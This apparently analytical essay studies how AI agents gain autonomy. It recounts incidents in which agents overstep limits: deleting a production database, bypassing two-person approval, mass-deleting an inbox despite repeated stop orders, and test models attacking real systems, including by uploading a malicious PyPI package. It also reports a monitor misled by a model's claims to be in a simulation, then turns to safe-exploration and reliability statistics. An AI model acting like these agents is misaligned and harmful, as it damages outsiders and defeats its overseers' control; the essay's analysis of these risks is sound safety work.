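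The individual cases are more informative about how authority spreads. In two of them, an agent gained powers without anyone having to decide that its good record justified them. A programming agent used an access token that a company had issued for managing internet domains. The token could also delete live data, and the agent destroyed a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned a bug, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve production changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

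People can also supervise a system less after it has performed well, even if no one has formally given it more autonomy. Wang and colleagues cite the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla whose driver had used Autopilot regularly for months. Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes of the last trip, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. The driver was still responsible for supervising the system, but months without trouble had apparently made supervision seem unnecessary.

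Neither study recorded whether failures came soon after the owner gave the agent more to do. Detailed accounts of single incidents can help answer that question, but they can't show how often it happens.

### From a test inbox to a real one

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, used an autonomous assistant called OpenClaw to sort a small test inbox. In February 2026, after it had behaved well for weeks, she pointed it at her real inbox. According to her posts, reproduced by Willison (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages in bulk. A screenshot shows that she told it to stop three times, at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., while it continued. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

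Accounts of the damage differ. Wang and colleagues report that more than 200 emails were permanently lost, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records only an attempt to delete them. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes a conference speaker who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

Yue apparently gave the agent the same kinds of actions and the same instructions for her real inbox as for the test inbox. The real inbox was larger, and its contents were more valuable. Its size made the run long enough to trigger compaction. Yue's explanation is that the resulting summary lost her instruction to wait.

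By that account, the agent's track record came from short runs in which it could still read the instruction. If Yue ran it once a day for three weeks, 21 clean runs would put an upper bound of 13% on its failure rate, and only for inboxes like the test one. Probably none of those runs involved an inbox large enough to trigger compaction. The agent was also able to delete mail without asking during the test, and only a sentence in its instructions told it not to.

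In replies quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue called this a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success had made her overconfident. She said another possible cause was a leftover instruction to be proactive in the agent's configuration files. She had deleted every such instruction she could find before the incident, but didn't yet know whether she had missed one.

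Compaction is still a plausible trigger, since *Lost in Context Compaction* later produced the same kind of failure in a controlled test. A lost instruction can account for the first deletion, but it doesn't fully explain what followed, because Yue's orders to stop were new. The software may not have passed her messages to the model until it had finished its current work, or the model may have read them and carried on. The agent later admitted that it had broken her instruction and stored a rule to get approval in future. Its admission is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible confession without any record of why it acted. The new rule is the same sort of safeguard as the old one, though it may last longer because it is in stored memory.

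Yue could have limited the risk by letting the agent read the real inbox but not delete from it. The agent could still have made the suggestions she wanted, and a lost instruction would have mattered much less.

### Cybersecurity tests with an open connection

In a second group of incidents, agents got more latitude by accident. In 2026, four Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by an outside partner had left a connection open. Anthropic's assessment, published in September, describes seven runs, lasting between 10 and 34 hours, in which models used the connection to attack outsiders' systems.

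Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. The model read that a user at its fictional target regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had yet registered on PyPI, the public package repository. It spent hundreds of steps looking for an email address and phone number to open an account, then uploaded malicious code to the real PyPI under that name. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database.

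Several restrictions were missing at once. The models could reach the whole internet, worked for many hours on their own, and ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic later ran those filters on records of the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that they would have blocked all three. A clean record from ordinary customers would therefore have reflected both the model and the filters, much as the refund agent's record reflects both the agent and the clerk.

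Anthropic had regularly run tests from this partner before releasing models, and had audited the models for misaligned behaviour. These audits gave no warning of anything so severe. Anthropic says it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and lacked an intended solution within the exercise's limits. Two of the models lost their targets partway through. An internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable.

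Such situations were rare. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work found no further incidents of similar severity. But when Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The rates for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%. These figures probably overstate the danger, because another AI system was trying to draw out bad behaviour, and any model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct. Even so, the total number of incidents is a poor guide to what a model will do once it is in this position.

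### What the models believed

Anthropic's first report, on July 30, said the incidents happened because the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. The models' written reasoning supported this, since Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation. In September the company withdrew that explanation as too confident. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

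Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the run without its history. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, while the original model had clearly said so at only 1% of its steps. Researchers also restarted the run from just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, and edited the evidence. With stronger signs that the target was real, the share of restarts in which the model said it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time either way. When the output included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

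The model's own recent turns also affected whether it stopped. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of restarts when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed the reminder. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in much simpler tasks.

Given the same kind of access, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to solve its exercise. It then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account. When researchers paused the run to ask, it usually said that the company was real but that it had permission. Further evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the share of restarts in which it touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and in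 those it mostly took read-only actions. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced the share to zero. A safeguard designed around Mythos 5's stated mistake, such as clearer labels on real systems, might therefore not have stopped Opus 4.7.

It is still unclear whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found some signs of unspoken doubt, but considers them inconclusive. It found no single cause in training, though it suspects that rewards for exploiting flawed exercises contributed to the recklessness. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

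Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, but the open connection wasn't the whole cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions even though the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The lack of a working way to give up probably contributed as well. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise as soon as it lost its target and seven more times afterwards, but the command didn't work. When researchers restarted the internal model's run with a working command for giving up, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target. This fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that some agents cheat less when they can hand an impossible task back to a person.

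The incidents also cast doubt on how well a record can be checked afterwards. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reviews transcripts for sabotage and recklessness, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. With the model's reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. An owner who relies on the agent's explanations when reviewing logs could be misled in the same way.

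### Salespeople promoted to manager

Employers also promote people for doing well in their current job. According to the Peter Principle, a half-joking rule named after the educator Laurence Peter, organisations keep promoting people who do well until they reach a job they do badly. Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue tested this in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, a 2018 working paper on 53,035 sales workers at 214 American firms, 1,531 of whom became sales managers.

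The firms were more likely to promote workers who sold more. Among those promoted, however, a worker who had sold twice as much as another before promotion tended to be a worse manager, with subordinates' sales about 7.5% lower. Having shared sales with colleagues was a better sign of a good manager.

The negative relationship among new managers can come from how firms choose whom to promote, even if skill at selling doesn't make people bad at managing. A firm that promotes a mediocre seller has probably seen other signs of managerial talent, while a star seller may get the job without them. A shop could make a similar mistake if it gave write access to whichever agent had the fewest rejected refund drafts, without looking at how the agents verified customers' identities.

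The comparison works best when a grant of autonomy amounts to a new job. A new sales manager largely stops selling and starts supervising, whereas an agent whose refund limit rises from $50 to $60 keeps doing nearly the same work. The study also compares different people with one another, while a shop usually wants to know how one agent will change. It measures average sales, which can fall by 7.5% without any disaster, but the shop is often more worried about rare, serious losses.

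Firms may also have a good reason to promote their best sellers, since the prospect of promotion encourages everyone else to sell more. A shop gets no comparable benefit from rewarding software. However, it can test a copy of the agent on invented accounts before giving it more autonomy, and it can withdraw that autonomy the next day, while demoting a manager is slow and unpleasant. An unsuitable manager affects one team, but because customers run copies of the same agent, a software company that loosens a popular agent's default permissions exposes all its customers to the same weakness at once.

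## Theory of safe exploration: when a small step can be justified by what has been seen

A shop can raise its AI agent's refund limit a few dollars at a time, whereas promoting a salesperson to manager changes the whole job at once. If each increase is small enough, it might seem that the agent's record so far always justifies the next one.

Strictly speaking, past observations alone can't justify widening an agent's autonomy. If every situation, action and consequence under the new grant also occurred under the old one, the grant allows nothing new. An agent that can already issue automatic refunds of up to $50 gains nothing from permission to refund $40. A limit of $51 does allow something new, but the log contains no automatic refund of $51. The shop would probably grant it without worry, because it expects $51 claims to turn out much like $50 claims. That expectation is an assumption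 from outside the log, and every real widening needs one like it.

Researchers in *safe exploration* study how a machine can learn by acting without doing harm along the way. They have had to make explicit the assumption that the world has some continuity, so that similar actions in similar states have similar results. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, prove that machines such as self-driving cars can't do without this assumption. Their machine may act only within a zone that its current model of the world shows to be safe. To enlarge the zone, it has to rule out some bad outcomes just outside using only data from inside, which is impossible without some continuity.

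### Testing near the edge

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) expressed the assumption as a number in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. One of their applications was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where a bad setting can be painful. A therapist wants to find the best setting but can't try them all.

The SafeOpt algorithm needs a few settings that the user already knows to be safe, a safety threshold that every tested setting must meet, and a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that safety can change per unit of distance between two settings. SafeOpt tests a setting from the safe set and calculates how low its true safety could be, given the noise in the measurements. It then adds to the safe set every setting close enough to the tested one to meet the threshold even if safety fell as fast as L allows. For the next test, it picks the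 most uncertain setting among those that might be the best and those whose results might enlarge the safe set. Settings that might enlarge the set tend to lie near its edge.

In a test on film ratings, a film counted as "safe" if the user had rated it at least as high as the average of all ratings. For one user, SafeOpt started from *Return of the Jedi* and moved on to *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of them safe. Within its first four suggestions, a standard algorithm without the safety rule suggested *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below that average.

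### Raising the refund limit

The same reasoning gives the shop a rule for its refund limit. Let r(x) be the chance that an automatic refund of x dollars ends in uncorrected harm. The shop wants r(x) to stay within 1% for refunds of every size, and not only on average. Suppose its evidence bounds the risk at 0.5% for $50 refunds, and it assumes that risk rises by at most 0.01 percentage points per dollar. For larger refunds, the risk in percent is then at most

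r(x) ≤ 0.5 + 0.01 · (x − 50),

which reaches 1 at x = 100. The shop can therefore raise the limit to $100. In general, if u is the upper bound on the risk at the current limit,

next limit = current limit + (1% − u) / L.

If new evidence at $100 gives a bound of 0.8%, only 0.2 points are left, so the next limit is $120.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, base a variant of SafeOpt on nearly the same rule, adding an allowance for measurement error. They prove that this variant never tests an unsafe setting if L and the allowance are both correct. The shop can't get such certainty because a single refund shows only whether harm occurred. It has to estimate a rate from many refunds, and the resulting bound holds at 95% confidence.

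The table shows how much evidence at a $100 limit would justify how large a step, if none of the cases ended in harm.

| Clean cases near $100 | Upper bound on risk | Next limit |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1.0% | $100 |
| 373 | 0.8% | $120 |
| 598 | 0.5% | $150 |
| 5,990 | 0.05% | $195 |

However much evidence the shop collects, the next limit can't exceed $200, because the risk could reach 1% at that limit even if it is zero at $100.

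The clean cases have to come from refunds near the limit. Suppose that only 60 of the 598 cases behind the original 0.5% were refunds of $40 to $50, and the rest were smaller. Those 60 cases alone give an upper bound of 4.9% on the risk, which is too high to justify even the present limit. Even if all 598 came from that range, the risk at $50 could be up to 0.1 percentage points higher than at $40, so the bound at $50 would be 0.6% and the next limit would be $90.

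Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, build the same correction into their error bound. The bound has one term for noise, which shrinks as nearby measurements accumulate, and another equal to L times the width of the range that counts as nearby, which more data doesn't reduce. The shop could reduce the second term by counting only refunds of $48 to $50, but would then wait much longer for enough cases.

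Raising the limit from $50 to $500 in steps of $50 takes nine stages of 598 clean cases each, or 5,382 in total, all near the limit in force at the time. To be 95% confident that all nine bounds hold together, the shop needs 1,036 clean cases per stage instead. Even if the true risk were 0.4%, which the shop would tolerate, a run of 598 cases would have only about a 9% chance of being clean.

### A jump at $200

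Suppose that organised fraudsters ignore refunds below $200, so the risk is 0.5% below that amount and 3% from there on. If the current limit is $180 and the bound is 0.5%, the rule allows a new limit of $230. Refunds between $200 and $230 then carry three times the permitted risk. The shop's arithmetic was correct, but it could not have detected the jump in risk from refunds below $200, however many it observed.

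The shop could choose L large enough to allow for such a jump anywhere. But a rise of 2.5 points within one dollar requires an L of 2.5 points per dollar, which would limit the first step from $50 to 20 cents. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, say that safety is impossible to guarantee without prior knowledge, and give a discontinuous safety function as their example. If the shop knows where the jump is, perhaps because its own rules on receipts change at $200, it can stop just below that amount.

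Small steps still help when the assumption fails. With a limit of $230, the shop has about a 95% chance of at least one failure in its first 100 refunds above $200, and no single loss exceeds $230. If it had gone straight to $500, each failure could have cost more than twice as much. Small steps only help in this way if the shop finds out about failures before it raises the limit again.

SafeOpt also assumes that the function stays the same while the algorithm explores it. Refund risk may change, because even a $50 claim may become riskier once people learn that the shop pays up to $500 without a human check. Fraudsters need time to discover a new limit, so the first few hundred refunds at each stage could include less fraud than later ones.

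### How far small steps can reach

The *reachable safe set* contains every setting that repeated steps of this kind could show to be safe, given a starting point and a measurement accuracy. To construct it, Sui and colleagues suppose that the algorithm measures safety throughout the current set to within an error of ε. They add every setting that must then be safe given L, measure again in the larger set, and continue until no more settings qualify.

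The reachable safe set can be smaller than the set of settings that are safe. Suppose the true refund risk is 0.4% at $50 and rises by 0.002 percentage points per dollar, so the risk stays within the allowed 1% up to $350. The shop doesn't know this slope and still assumes it could be as high as 0.01. If it can measure risk only to within 0.2 points, its first step is $40. The steps then shrink, and the refund limit approaches $250, where the true risk of 0.8% plus the measurement error equals 1%. The shop would need more accurate measurements to go further.

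If its assumptions hold, then with a probability the user chooses in advance, SafeOpt tests only safe settings and, after a finite number of tests, finds one almost as good as the best in the reachable safe set. The guarantee does not cover any better settings outside that set. Yang, Zheng and Li reach a similar conclusion for their machine. The safe zone and the model improve each other until neither can improve further, and some actions outside the final zone may also be safe.

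They also point out that safe regions can be disconnected. Suppose that above $300 the shop pays only after the customer has returned the goods, so the risk falls back to 0.5%. Automatic refunds of $400 would then be acceptable, but an agent that starts at $50 can't reach them in small steps because the steps end at $200. The shop would need a second starting point above $300. For example, the clerk could approve the agent's drafts for refunds of that size until the shop has a record of how they turn out.

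### Being able to go back

SafeOpt can test any setting in the safe set at any time, but a rover on Mars has to drive to each place, and it could roll down a gentle slope into a crater that it can't climb out of. Turchetta and colleagues therefore added two conditions to the smoothness rule in their algorithm SafeMDP. The rover must be able to reach a new place from the places already known to be safe, and it must be able to return to them without crossing unsafe ground. They prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP explores everything that meets all these requirements, up to the accuracy of its measurements, without entering an unsafe place or getting stuck.

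For the refund agent, returning corresponds to the shop undoing what the agent did. Lowering the limit back to $50 isn't enough, because that doesn't recover money already paid out. If the agent pays in store credit, the shop can cancel a wrong refund until the customer spends it, but a bank transfer may be impossible to recover as soon as it is sent. Store credit is therefore a better way to try a higher limit, even if the agent makes just as many mistakes.

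SafeMDP assumes that each action has one known result. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows for random results, as when a rover skids on sand or a household robot pushes an unfamiliar object. The robot may visit a place only if the place is safe and the robot can get there and back safely whatever the random results. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantees to vehicles that move continuously, such as cars.

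All three methods require advance knowledge of how the machine's actions can move it from one state to another. In the work by Shinde and colleagues, this includes the probability of each result. A shop doesn't have this knowledge about a language-model agent, which may handle the same complaint differently on two occasions. The shop can make a mistake reversible, but it can't list every state the agent might get into and check that the agent can get back from each one.

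### Where the smoothness bound comes from

The refund calculation depends heavily on the assumed maximum of 0.01 points per dollar. If the true maximum is 0.02, the risk at the new $100 limit could be 1.5%. If the shop cautiously assumes 0.05, its first step is $10 instead of $50, and it needs 45 stages instead of nine to reach $500.

The shop's log is not enough to establish L, because L must be a maximum that also holds above $50, where the shop has no data. If the risk was 0.2% at $20 and 0.5% at $50, it rose by 0.01 percentage points per dollar on average, but it may have risen faster somewhere in between. Fiedler and colleagues explain that estimating L properly requires tests, which already have to be safe. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that finding an upper bound on L in practice "is not trivial", even for machines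 whose physics engineers understand well.

Fiedler and colleagues also measured what happens when users get a related assumption wrong. Besides L, SafeOpt uses a second measure of the function's smoothness to calculate how wide its confidence intervals should be. Many implementations use a fixed multiplier instead. The researchers ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function, with a correct L and a multiplier of 2, and it tested something unsafe in 2,862 runs. When they calculated the intervals properly, there were no unsafe tests. When they calculated the intervals but assumed the function was smoother than it was, 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe, although the algorithm was set to allow only about 100.

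Murali and colleagues tested their algorithm on a map of Martian terrain in which a sixth of the cells were too steep. It never entered an unsafe cell, while an older method did so once. They also report that it certified 1,979 safe states, against 674 for the older method, but the 40-by-40 map has only 1,600 cells, so those figures can't be simple counts of cells. They reused the value of L from an artificial grid. The absence of unsafe moves is encouraging about the algorithm, but it doesn't establish that this value was a true upper bound for the terrain.

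Some methods avoid L. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, call it difficult to set and rely on the statistical model alone, so safety depends on choosing the right model. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, don't need the right model either. They use data from a policy (a rule for choosing actions) known to be safe to decide how far an untested policy may depart from it, while keeping the risk within a level the user has set. This could suit an agent that starts to take familiar actions more or less often. It is less clear how data from the old policy could be used to predict how the agent will use a tool that the old policy never had.

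The choice of distance measure is also an assumption. Measuring it in dollars is convenient, but a $90 claim may concern a type of product that the shop has never refunded automatically. A measure with more variables would capture such differences but, as with coverage, would leave most new claims far from any old one. SafeOpt is already hard to apply to much simpler problems of this kind. Fiedler and colleagues describe using it on continuous problems with even a moderate number of variables as very challenging.

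### Permissions with no halfway point

Permission to delete customer records is either on or off. The shop could call the distance between the two settings 1, but L would then have to be the largest possible difference in risk between an agent that can delete records and one that can't. The smoothness rule doesn't help here, because that difference is what the shop wants to find out.

Sometimes the shop can create intermediate steps, such as letting the agent delete only records it created, then duplicates, then inactive accounts. These steps have an order, but there is no natural measure of the distance between them. The agent's success at deleting its own test entries doesn't show how much riskier it would be to let it delete a customer's order history.

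Rationing works better, because it needs no assumption about similarity. Suppose the shop's bound on its existing work is 0.5%, and its software lets the agent use the delete permission in at most one case in 200. Even if every deletion were harmful, the overall failure rate would be at most

0.995 × 0.5% + 0.5% = 0.9975%,

which is just within 1%. SafeOpt wouldn't permit this, since it requires every single test to be safe, but it may be acceptable to a shop that can tolerate a few failures.

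The shop needs two other conditions instead. Having the permission mustn't make the agent's other work worse, and a single deletion mustn't do much more damage than an ordinary failure. A command that wipes the whole database would count as one deletion, so the shop would also have to cap the number of records per command. Rationing is also slow, since 598 deletions at this rate take 119,600 cases.

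### Permissions that are dangerous together

An agent can leak customers' private files only if it can read them and send data outside the company. An agent with just one of these permissions may have a spotless record, but an agent with both can still send a customer's file to a stranger.

A smoothness rule that counted permissions would miss this. Adding mail is one step whether or not the agent can already read the files, but the added risk differs greatly between the two cases. For L to be an upper bound, it would have to cover the most dangerous addition to any existing set of permissions, and the rule would then probably forbid every step. Testing all the combinations isn't practical either. Ten permissions make 45 pairs and 1,024 sets, even before the shop considers the order in which the agent uses them.

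So when the shop considers a new permission, it has to examine what the agent could do with that permission and all the ones the agent already has. It might decide never to let the same agent both read private files and send mail. But two agents that can message each other may still have that combination, with one reading the files and the other sending the mail. If the shop does grant both permissions, only evidence from an agent that had both counts towards the next step.

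### Trying the next stage first

The shop can try to learn about the next stage before granting it. In a shadow run, for example, the agent proposes refunds on $400 claims while the clerk still decides them. If the clerk can recognise wrong proposals and finds none in 598, at most 0.5% of the agent's proposals on such claims are wrong. The shop can do this for all amounts up to $500 at once, without waiting for nine stages.

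A shadow run might therefore reveal a jump at $200, depending on the cause. If the agent misreads the warranty rules for expensive goods, its proposals will contain the error. If the jump comes from fraudsters attracted by automatic payment, the run probably won't reveal it, because the clerk still decides and the fraudsters have no new reason to come.

Shadow runs show the agent's choices but not their consequences. They are also weak evidence about long runs. If the agent proposes correcting an address and nobody makes the change, its next step starts from a situation that wouldn't exist under the real grant. The software can report that the change succeeded, but then it has to simulate the results of everything that follows.

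A sandbox, an isolated copy of the system with invented customers, supplies those results. The agent can issue refunds, edit accounts and build on its own mistakes for days without affecting anyone. How much the shop can learn depends on how closely the invented customers resemble real ones. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, accept a simulator as a source of prior knowledge, but only with a bound on how far it differs from reality. If the sandbox shows a risk of 0.2% for $400 refunds and the true figure can't be more than 0.5 percentage points higher, the real risk is at most 0.7%.

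The shop could estimate this gap by comparing the sandbox with its real log for refunds under $50. If the sandbox shows 0.2% and the log shows 0.4%, the gap is 0.2 percentage points. To use that figure at $400, the shop has to assume that the gap doesn't grow much with the refund amount, which is another smoothness assumption. The sandbox may still be worth building, since its error could change more slowly with the amount than the risk does. But its invented customers never learn the limit, so they will probably be least realistic at the amounts that attract fraud.

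Vignola and colleagues handle uncertainty about the environment by sampling many plausible versions of it and requiring a policy to meet the safety limit in every one. The shop could do something similar with sandboxes in which customers forge receipts rarely, often, or only for amounts just under the limit. The paper's proven guarantee requires at least one version to be close to the real environment, and the shop would need this too.

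The trial comes closer to real work if the agent edits a copy of the actual customer database and the software transfers its changes only after a check. The shop could also hold each refund for three days before sending it. Either arrangement gives the shop the kind of way back that SafeMDP requires, as long as somebody notices the mistake in time. A three-day hold doesn't help with fraud that surfaces after a month. And if the clerk reviews the held refunds, the shop has kept its approval step, so the results again reflect the clerk as well as the agent.

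All these trials also assume that the agent behaves as it would in real work. It might behave better if it recognises a test, as Claude Opus 5.5 may have done in Kanchi's experiments, and a careless agent could then do as well in trials as a careful one. It might also behave worse, because an agent that thinks nothing is real has less reason to be careful. The trial would then exaggerate the risk, unless the agent also mistakes real systems for simulated ones, as Claude Mythos 5 appeared to do when it attacked outside companies.

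The shop can make a shadow run harder to recognise by using live complaints, the usual tools and the same instructions as before. This works best for single decisions. In a longer run, the agent may look up an address it has just corrected and find the old one still there.

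## Conservative statistics: how much old evidence survives a change of stage

Suppose the shop has raised its refund limit after some trials. It now has thousands of clean cases from the old limit and a few hundred from the new one. It could pool the two logs as if nothing had changed, or start counting again from zero. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems and their software, comes close to starting again, since it accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest that this rule is too strict. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old evidence is still relevant, though less so, and it is difficult to work out how much less.

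### Stating only what one can defend

Bayesian statistics starts from a *prior*, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate before seeing the evidence. Updating the prior on the evidence gives the probability that the failure rate lies below some limit, which the zero-failure bound does not provide. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior.

Say the shop requires that at most 0.1% of cases end in harm. From tests and experience with similar agents, it is 80% confident that the agent's true rate is 0.01% or lower, but it does not know how to divide the other 20% among the higher rates. If it puts the 80% at 0.01% and spreads the 20% evenly for convenience, then after 100 cases without harm it will be 99.8% confident that the agent meets the requirement. Nearly all of this increase comes from the unsupported assumption that a bad agent would cause harm so often that it would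 already have done so.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids such assumptions. The shop states only the 80% belief, considers every prior that agrees with it, and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work out the worst case. After a clean record, it is a prior with 80% at exactly 0.01% and 20% just above 0.1%, because a bad agent that barely misses the requirement is the hardest to tell from a good one. After n clean cases, the shop's confidence is then

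0.8 · 0.9999^n / (0.8 · 0.9999^n + 0.2 · 0.999^n).

This is 81% after 100 clean cases and reaches 95% after 1,731.

The answer still depends heavily on the starting belief. Zhao and colleagues ask how many miles without a fatal accident would show, with 95% confidence, that a self-driving car is as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. They suggest basing the starting belief on how often similar systems, developed and checked in similar ways, turned out to be as good as intended. Agents built on language models have only a short history of this kind.

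### A car in a milder season

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a change of conditions. In its example, a self-driving car has operated in a city through autumn and winter without failure, and now continues into spring and summer. The car and the roads stay the same, but difficult combinations of weather, light and traffic fall from 14% of scenarios to 9%.

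Their example uses the same figures as the shop's. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The assessor wants to establish that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in the new season. The assessor is also 90% confident that the new season is *no worse than* the old one, meaning the car's failure rate is no higher. The drop from 14% to 9% supports this belief, but the 90% figure is a judgement.

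With 200 clean scenarios in the new season and none in the old, the paper gives a confidence of 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean old scenarios raises it to 89.9%, with smaller gains as more are added. The paper equates those 1,000 old scenarios with about 120 new ones, so an old scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a new one.

These figures are hard to reconcile. In a worst case of this type, one clean new scenario raises the odds that the car meets the target by only about 0.1%, so going from 84.4% to 89.9% with new scenarios alone would take about 500 of them, not 120. The source of the difference is unclear because the paper omits the proof of its theorem, so the exchange rate is best treated as a rough illustration.

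The value of old evidence also depends strongly on how confident the assessor is that the new stage is no worse than the old one. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no worse, the car needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million new miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The 170 million is more than the first city required, partly because the assessor here has no separate belief about how safe the car is in the second city.

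### How much an endless record is worth

A longer clean record from the old setting can lower the worst-case confidence in the new one. If we are 90% confident overall that the new setting is no worse, there is a 10% chance that it is worse. In the worst case, all of that 10% belongs to a system that is almost perfect in the old setting and just misses the requirement in the new one. Such a system would produce a very long clean record in the old setting, so seeing that record makes this possibility more likely. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a "too good to be true" case.

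Salako and colleagues published a formula for beliefs of this form. Using the figures from the season example and no new scenarios, confidence peaks at about 83% after 2,200 clean old scenarios and falls to 72% after 10,000. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that the curve flattens, but they plot at most 1,000 old scenarios, so their results do not show that it stays level.

The fall is prevented if the assessor holds a stronger belief, with 90% confidence that the new setting is no worse than the old one *however safe the old one was*. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) proves that the worst-case confidence then approaches a fixed limit as the old record grows. The table compares this limit with the confidence from new cases alone, using the same figures as before.

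| Clean new cases | No old record | Endless clean old record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% |
| 500 | 86% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 98% |

With no new cases, the limit is the 90% confidence in "no worse". Even an endless old record replaces only about 900 new cases, letting the assessor reach 95% after 830 new cases instead of 1,731.

The shop would find the stronger belief hard to hold if widening the agent's autonomy removes the clerk. Fewer errors in the log may only mean that the clerk was better, so a cleaner log can make the shop less sure that the next stage is no worse.

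### Is a wider grant ever "no worse"?

Salako and colleagues list several grounds for believing that a change has not reduced safety. The most convincing is the addition of an independent safety monitor that can stop dangerous actions. If the rest of the system is unchanged, the new system fails only in cases where the old one would have failed too, so the failure rate can't rise. The clerk is a monitor of this kind, so by the same reasoning, removing the clerk can't lower the failure rate and may raise it.

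A new tool usually has a similar effect, because it adds ways to fail without removing any. The exception is a tool that the agent uses in place of something harmful. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 cheated much less when it could hand a faulty task to a person, so a shop could reasonably argue that adding such an option makes the agent no worse.

The season example rests on a different argument. If the car's chance of failing in each type of scenario stays the same and the dangerous types become rarer, the overall failure rate must fall. A higher refund limit makes the riskier cases more common, because it lets in larger claims, which are more tempting to forge. The chance of failure in each type of case may also change, as it did when Yu and colleagues gave Llama a payment tool.

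Owners widen an agent's autonomy mainly to make it more useful. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues recognise that a change made for performance may not improve safety, and they leave such changes to future work. It is plausible to be 90% confident that the next stage is no worse when a car moves to better weather, but that confidence would be hard to defend for most widenings of autonomy.

The shop might be able to defend a weaker belief, such as that the failure rate will rise at most tenfold. An old rate of at most 0.01% would then imply a new rate of at most 0.1%. But establishing that bound on the old rate takes about 30,000 cases without a failure, and the justification for the tenfold limit has to come from outside the log.

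The shop could also make the trial harder than the real job. Salako and colleagues describe stress tests in which difficult demands are more common than in real use, while each type of demand stays realistic. For example, if the shop expects few forged receipts from real customers, it could give the agent its full $500 powers in a sandbox where a fifth of the receipts are forged. Live work would then be easier than the trial, and it would again be reasonable to believe that the agent will do no worse there. This works only if real forgeries are as likely to fool the agent as invented ones.

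### A cap on carry-over

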